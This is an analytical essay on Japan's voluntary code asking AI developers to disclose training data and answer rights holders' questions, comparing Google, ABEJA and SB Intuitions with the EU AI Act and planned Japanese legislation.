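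A crawler needs URLs to run. *Building a Crawling Platform for an Original Japanese Web Corpus* (Ishihara, 2026), a set of slides on SB Intuitions' own crawler, describes the usual design as a loop that fetches pages and adds new URLs to a queue. ABEJA or its supplier must therefore have had the URLs while the crawler was running. They could easily have lost them later, particularly if nobody expected to need them, but firms choose which records to keep and can change that choice.

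At the April hearing, ABEJA's speaker described a list of front pages that crawlers commonly keep. The speaker was not necessarily describing ABEJA's own practice, so the company may not have such a list. If it does, it could often confirm that it crawled a newspaper's domain. ABEJA's explanation would have been much stronger if the company had said whether it has one.

The invitation to search the public datasets is useful because anyone can do so without preparing a lawsuit or promising anything. A writer can also search for sentences from her novel instead of a web address and find copies from any website, which Principle 2 does not offer. She would need to download large files and know how to search them, which would be easier for a large publisher. If she found nothing, her novel could still be in the datasets that ABEJA has not published.

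ABEJA also cannot account for most of the training data behind some of its Japanese models, which build on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. ABEJA chose only the data for the additional training, which was much smaller than the body of data Alibaba had already used. Alibaba was not on the list either, so rights holders have no registered firm to ask about that earlier data.

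### SB Intuitions' undertaking

Of the three firms, only SB Intuitions agreed to answer questions from rights holders and users. Rights holders can ask whether a URL is in its training and validation data or among the sources of that data. Users can ask the same about the URL of content that is identical or similar to something they generated.

The reference to sources is helpful because it lets a developer give a partial answer. The developer may be able to confirm that it collected data from a website even if it cannot trace one page through every later step.

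SB Intuitions undertakes to answer requests only "to the extent that it judges reasonable", taking into account how it has stored and managed its records. This resembles the code's own limit to information that a firm can easily access and verify, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. It raises the question of whether the company could call a request unreasonable because the person asking might sue it. The condition's focus on records suggests that it concerns what the company can look up, and the company would need to explain separately a refusal for any other reason.

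The company has also published a policy on what its answers cover and roughly how long they take, and it accepts requests through its inquiry form. The code sets no deadline for answers, but an illustrator who gets no reply within the company's stated period can cite the policy in a complaint.

How useful the undertaking is in practice depends on SB Intuitions' records, which are especially relevant because the company built its own crawler. Many developers of Japanese models start from Common Crawl, the public web archive. Ishihara explains that only about 5 percent of the archive is in Japanese and that it takes a limited number of URLs from each domain, so it may miss much of what a useful site contains. SB Intuitions built the crawler to collect more of this material.

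A Japanese publisher has good reason to ask SB Intuitions about its articles, because the company's crawler, designed to go deeper into valuable Japanese sites, may have collected some that Common Crawl never reached. The publisher can search Common Crawl's public index by web address itself, but only SB Intuitions can check its own crawl.

SB Intuitions' position also weakens Google's claim that answering by URL does not reflect technical reality, because SB Intuitions is much smaller, has similar kinds of data and thinks it can give useful answers within stated limits. Google's larger datasets and older systems mean the work would take more effort, but it also has far more engineers. Evidence from actual requests would strengthen the comparison, such as how many SB Intuitions received, how many it answered and how long it took. The company could publish those figures at its first yearly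 review without revealing anyone's dispute.

### What a rights holder can now find out

The disclosures contain less new information about training data than the number of headings might suggest. Google had already published its list of crawlers and its instructions for Google-Extended. A site operator who followed those instructions in 2023 does not need to change anything in response to the code.

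Some of SB Intuitions' sources were also public. Its description of Sarashina2, an earlier model from 2024, named the Japanese part of Common Crawl as the source of the model's Japanese training text. The description also named the English dataset and explained that the company had removed a collection of books from it because of copyright infringement. That is more informative than the secretariat's specimen, which has only the words "carried out" for web crawling.

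The firms' positions on individual requests are new and have practical consequences. A lawyer representing an illustrator no longer has to write to Google and wait months to learn that it does not answer questions about URLs. She can quote its published reasons in a court application and ask Google to state whether the records are missing or secret. If Google told the court that it could search its crawl records by domain, it would find it difficult to leave its explanation under the code unchanged.

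ABEJA's statement gives a claimant reason not to base a case on obtaining a list of crawled URLs from the company. She would do better to search the public datasets first, then ask a court for the remaining training text, where a distinctive passage from her work would be recognisable even without its URL.

She can fill in a form from SB Intuitions, which has publicly agreed to reply. A user worried about a generated passage can do the same.

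The three disclosures, taken together, help illustrators least. Sarashina is best known as a family of language models, so SB Intuitions' answers will probably matter more to people whose work is text. Illustrators would most want to question Google, which offers widely used image generators, but it has declined to answer.

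## Whether a voluntary code is enough

Google and ABEJA accepted the code and then declined to answer questions from rights holders and users, as the code allows. People were arguing about this freedom long before anyone registered. Some wanted binding rules at once, while others wanted to try the code first and legislate if it failed. Much of the AI industry preferred a voluntary code to a law but wanted to remove the code's most demanding parts.

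### Reasons to start without a law

A voluntary code can start quickly. The secretariat presented its first draft in December 2025 and accepted registrations ten months later, without a vote in the Diet. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the duty to publish a summary of training data applied only from August 2025. Japan can legislate faster than that, but its AI Promotion Act requires very little of companies. *Japan's AI Legislation* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026) counts only one of the Act's 28 articles as addressed in substance to businesses.

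Supporters also expect disclosure to benefit the firms that make it. In the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, one respondent argued that reasonable disclosure earns a firm trust and customers, and that this market discipline is effective. Another thought that a published account of a firm's internal controls could help its directors defend themselves against liability. Buyers could also use the disclosures when choosing a supplier.

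These hopes depend on one another. If a publisher worried about lawsuits chose K because a rival had published nothing, the rival might publish a page of its own to win back customers. This requires buyers to read the pages, care about what they find, and tell true statements from false ones.

The government can also revise a code quickly. Koji Okumura told the panel on 18 August that both the people who ask for information and the firms that hold it are unsure what firms should provide, because the field is so new. He saw the code as a reference point that the government could improve gradually. This is a good argument because legislators passing a law in 2025 might have settled on web addresses before anyone knew how well developers could search for them. However, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat promised constant review without setting a date or saying what would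 count as failure.

### What the industry groups want

The Business Software Alliance welcomed the August text's statement that the code is not binding, but still wanted the government to delete Principles 2 and 3. It argued that what a developer trained on is not directly relevant to liability for infringement, that copyright law already provides remedies against infringing output, and that the two principles would encourage abusive and expensive lawsuits.

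The claim about liability is hard to reconcile with Japanese law, under which the presence of a work in the training data can establish reliance. Answers could also prevent some lawsuits. An illustrator whose drawing has appeared only on her own website has much less reason to sue if she is told clearly that the training data did not include that site.

The Alliance also pointed to California's AB 412, a bill that would have required developers to disclose, at a copyright owner's request, which works they had trained on. According to the Alliance, the legislature dropped the bill because nobody had properly analysed its effect on the state's economy, and Japan should not rush either. But AB 412 would have created a legal duty, so its failure is a reason to be careful about legislation. A voluntary trial is one way to gather the missing evidence on costs.

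The Japan Association of New Economy's *Submission of Comments on the Cabinet Office's Draft* (2026) proposed that firms set the level of detail by their own "economically rational judgment". It also proposed leaving individual requests under Principle 2 to the courts and letting firms choose whether to answer users' questions about web addresses. CCIA wanted firms to disclose only high-level information. If the drafters had followed all this advice, K could have published a few general paragraphs and answered no requests or questions. The three groups argue for a light burden, but they don't show that voluntary disclosure gives rights holders what they need.

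The eleven start-ups that filed a joint opinion in the consultation thought even a voluntary code was too burdensome. ABEJA, which presented the opinion to the panel in April 2026, argued that Article 30-4 removes copyright protection at the training stage, so a novel in a dataset deserves no more protection than footage from a fixed camera. It also compared generative AI to a photocopier, arguing that if someone copies a picture of a famous character, that person is to blame, and nobody asks the manufacturer to publish information or install safeguards.

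The photocopier comparison works when a user uploads a picture and asks for a copy, but not when the user types a few words and gets Doraemon, because a photocopier can only copy a picture it is given. The point about Article 30-4 also assumes that the developer stayed within the article's limits, and whether it did is one of the things rights holders are trying to find out.

### The demand for binding rules

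Some respondents to the consultation wrote that the rules should be compulsory, and some wanted penalties. One accepted voluntary measures at first but wanted the government to start work on legislation if a certain number of firms did not follow them. Another proposed official recommendations, public naming and restrictions on business for firms that give false or inadequate explanations.

The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, published *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026) two days after the panel approved the text. It was harsher, criticising the code for having no legal force or penalties and for strongly reflecting the wishes of business. The paper had a point about business influence, since most of the August changes favoured AI firms. But "gutted" suggests that officials removed enforcement powers from the text, and the December draft did not contain any.

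The organisations that spoke for rights holders in April were more accepting of the code. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the book, magazine and digital publishers supported it as a supplement to the law. Outside the code, they wanted stricter measures, including licences for training, severe sanctions for AI content made from illegally uploaded material, and liability for developers as well as users.

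The commercial broadcasters listed the code's weaknesses: it has no legal force, nobody reviews what firms publish, and it relies heavily on firms' initiative. They still asked the government to put it into operation and then keep working to make it more effective. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted the government to check what firms in Japan and abroad were doing, and to consider legal duties if the code did not work. Its representative said the industry ultimately hoped for requirements like those in the EU's AI Act.

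The broadcasters' complaint about review should concern honest firms too. One consultation respondent wanted the secretariat to examine disclosures under Principle 1 and publish the results, so that firms following the code would not be unfairly criticized. At present, a firm with a detailed, accurate page looks the same on the government's list as one with a careless page.

Penalties and reviews would still do little if they applied only to firms that had accepted the code. A developer that knowingly trained on pirated manga can stay off the list without legal penalty. An illustrator cannot tell that developer apart from one that believes the code does not cover it or one that has not yet filed. The broadcasters warned that the burden must not fall only on conscientious firms, and JEITA, which opposed the draft from the other side, shared this concern.

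*Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that many Japanese users welcomed the effort but doubted that large overseas companies would comply without enforcement. The first registrations partly support that doubt, since Google was the only large overseas developer on the October list.

### What AI developers disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a test of the argument about market pressure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to grade large AI developers on what they disclose. For the 2025 edition, published that December, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company earned one point for each indicator it satisfied. Some companies prepared reports for the researchers, who collected public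 information on the others.

The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers found that training data was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

| Company | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The fall in the average probably exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The totals also cover much more than training data. Even so, Meta had scored 60 a year earlier and Mistral 55, and both knew the researchers would publish a ranking. Japan's list has no scores, so it puts less pressure on companies than the index does.

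The companies at the top of the table give the market argument some support. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers may ask about training data before a contract is signed. Adobe, which the index does not score, has advertised its Firefly image generator since 2023 as trained on licensed and public-domain material, because its professional customers worry about infringement.

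Midjourney, by contrast, sells an image generator to many individuals and scored 14. Its customers want good pictures, and most of the illustrators who want to know about its training data are not customers. Market pressure therefore seems to work best for corporate buyers, who could have asked for the information in a contract anyway.

At the hearing on 23 April, Atsushi Okada asked JEITA whether suppliers of low-risk systems could use the code to advertise that they had trained only on licensed or in-house data. JEITA's representatives accepted that some might see it that way, but said that disclosure would still cost money and that firms could already publish such information under the government's AI guidelines. Suppliers of low-risk systems have the most favourable facts to disclose, so JEITA's lukewarm answer counts against the theory that the commercial benefits of disclosure cover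 its cost.

The record industry was more optimistic about what companies can do. Speaking for the international federation IFPI, the Japanese association's representative said that some very large technology companies already routinely disclose details such as the source of their training data. Asked for examples, the representative would not name the companies but mentioned the industry's partnerships with them. If this is accurate, disclosure is feasible for a company that wants something from the rights holder, such as a partnership, which an illustrator with one drawing cannot offer.

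Some developers resist disclosure even when the law requires it. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a state law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. The company is therefore unlikely to publish such a summary voluntarily in Japan.

### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to summarize their training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission gained the power to enforce both duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, order a developer to comply, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until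 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

The difference from Japan depends on what a developer does wrong.

| The developer's conduct | Japanese code | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing about its training data | It stays off the list | The Commission can order it to publish and can fine it |
| Publishes a summary too vague to be useful | Readers can criticise it | The Commission can ask for more information and order it to comply |
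| Gives the authorities false information | No penalty under the code | The Commission can fine it |
| Refuses to tell an illustrator whether it used her website | If it has accepted the code, it explains why | It has no duty under the act to answer her |

The last row matters most to individual artists. The EU can compel a general summary, but the AI Act has no equivalent to Principles 2 and 3, and its preamble states that the Commission's AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. Japan asks developers for more useful information but cannot require them to provide it. If Japan merely copied the EU's duties into law, more firms would publish information, but the illustrator would still have no answer about her gallery.

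ABEJA told the panel that the EU's approach is not the international norm, and that South Korea was about the only other country to have adopted a similar AI law. This is a fair objection to calling the EU's rules a global standard. It is weaker for a company like Google, which already has to publish an EU summary to sell its models in Europe. A similar Japanese duty would add little work for Google, but considerably more for a domestic start-up.

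### Public tenders and stock exchanges

A code without penalties can become compulsory in practice if a firm needs something from an organisation that requires compliance with it. Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive, had this in mind when he raised public tenders and stock-exchange listing reviews with the panel.

JEITA had raised a similar concern in April, saying that the draft's suggested link between firms' efforts under the code and their access to government projects and schemes could make the code strongly binding in practice. A respondent to the consultation feared that small firms unable to afford compliance would lose out when the government selected participants, and asked the government to drop the incentives. The August text no longer mentions them, but it does not prevent ministries from asking bidders about the code.

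If the ministry required bidders to carry out all three principles, they could no longer choose to explain instead, and Okada would be right to object. If it only required them to register, a bidder could still decline a principle and publish its reasons. That would be a mild way to bring in some of the missing companies, since firms such as Microsoft sell widely to governments. Start-ups would need time to prepare, and could perhaps have a later deadline than large firms.

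A stock exchange has less reason to get involved. It might reasonably want a company to tell investors about the risk of copyright lawsuits, but it does not need the company to answer an illustrator's letter. Neither kind of pressure would affect a foreign company that sells an image generator to individuals, has no public contracts and does not plan to list in Tokyo.

The public list had five names on it in October, so it does not yet seem to be compelling firms to take part on its own, although some respondents thought it would.

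### Legislation and stronger civil remedies

In its August reply to Atsushi Okada, the secretariat did not rule out a law if firms fail to respond constructively under Principles 2 and 3. It did not propose a bill or set a timetable, but the prospect of a law gives firms a reason to answer at least the easy questions.

The government's annual intellectual property plan could also make a difference. In *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*, Sekiguchi (2026) reported in June that the plan sets up work on the transparency code, stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. It also calls for companies to disclose more about the intellectual property they own, such as patents and brands, which is different from disclosing training data.

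Civil remedies are what a court can grant the winner of a lawsuit, mainly damages and an order to stop the infringement. Low damages discourage people from suing, because an illustrator may spend more on a lawyer than she can recover for one drawing. Collective enforcement could help by letting an organisation act for many rights holders and share the cost among them.

Both reforms could apply to developers that never accept the code, provided that Japanese copyright law covers what they did. They could also make developers less likely to answer questions voluntarily. If admitting that it copied a website could expose K to higher damages, or to a claim on behalf of ten thousand illustrators, K's lawyers would have a stronger reason to advise it not to answer.

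The government could address this with, for example, a law that lets a court presume a developer trained on a work if the developer unreasonably refused to say whether it had. The publishers made a similar proposal when they called for courts to infer reliance more readily. A developer with good records could rebut the presumption by producing them. The law would have to protect firms that honestly could not tell, especially for models trained before anyone expected such questions. But it would give firms a reason to keep an index for their next model.

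### The planned penalties in the AI Promotion Act

The government is also preparing to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act. The cabinet called for an "active and continuous review" of the act in its July 2026 AI plan, as One Asia Lawyers Group notes. A working group of seven experts began the review on 28 October, two days after registration opened under the code. Atsushi Okada and Yosuke Okada are both members, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review* (2026) reported.

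Article 16 of the present act lets the government collect information, analyse cases where AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and give businesses guidance and advice, but the government has no power to make them cooperate. At the first meeting, a member said that the arrangement worked in some respects but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law.

The working group had an outline of its conclusions by 18 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline for the AI Act Review* (2026), the outline records that some businesses refused to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16, though it does not identify the businesses or the inquiries. This matters for the code because it is the government's own evidence that some AI companies do not answer voluntary requests, even from the state.

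Companies also had to take positions on binding rules in this review. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient" and supported clear rules for the makers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions wanted any rules to work equally well against foreign services, since domestic firms would otherwise carry most of the burden. The companies were discussing safety, so Anthropic's statement does not commit it to supporting binding rules on training data.

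The outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further information, recommend measures and issue orders. A provider would face a penalty for refusing to report or for defying the authorities after they had intervened, but not simply for developing AI or for failing to take a precaution.

Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The government wants to finish it early and submit it to the Diet.

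As outlined, these penalties would not apply to intellectual property. The working group's draft of 11 November proposed new binding rules only for "specific risks" from AI systems above a certain level of capability. The later outline describes those risks as cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. It rejects a general law covering every AI risk and leaves other problems to existing laws and guidelines. For copyright, these are the Copyright Act, the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance and the code.

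The new rules would probably not cover an image generator like K-Image, because the outline considers exempting services whose specialised purpose makes them low-risk. They could well cover Google and OpenAI, but only on safety. An official investigating a cyberattack could demand a report from either company under threat of a penalty, while an illustrator asking about her gallery would still have to rely on the company's goodwill or go to court.

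The bill could change before it reaches the Diet. Article 16 refers to harm to people's "rights and interests", which is broad enough to include copyright, so lawmakers could in theory also back inquiries into copyright harm with penalties. The outline suggests they won't, since it ties compulsory reports to serious harm and asks the government to take care with trade secrets.
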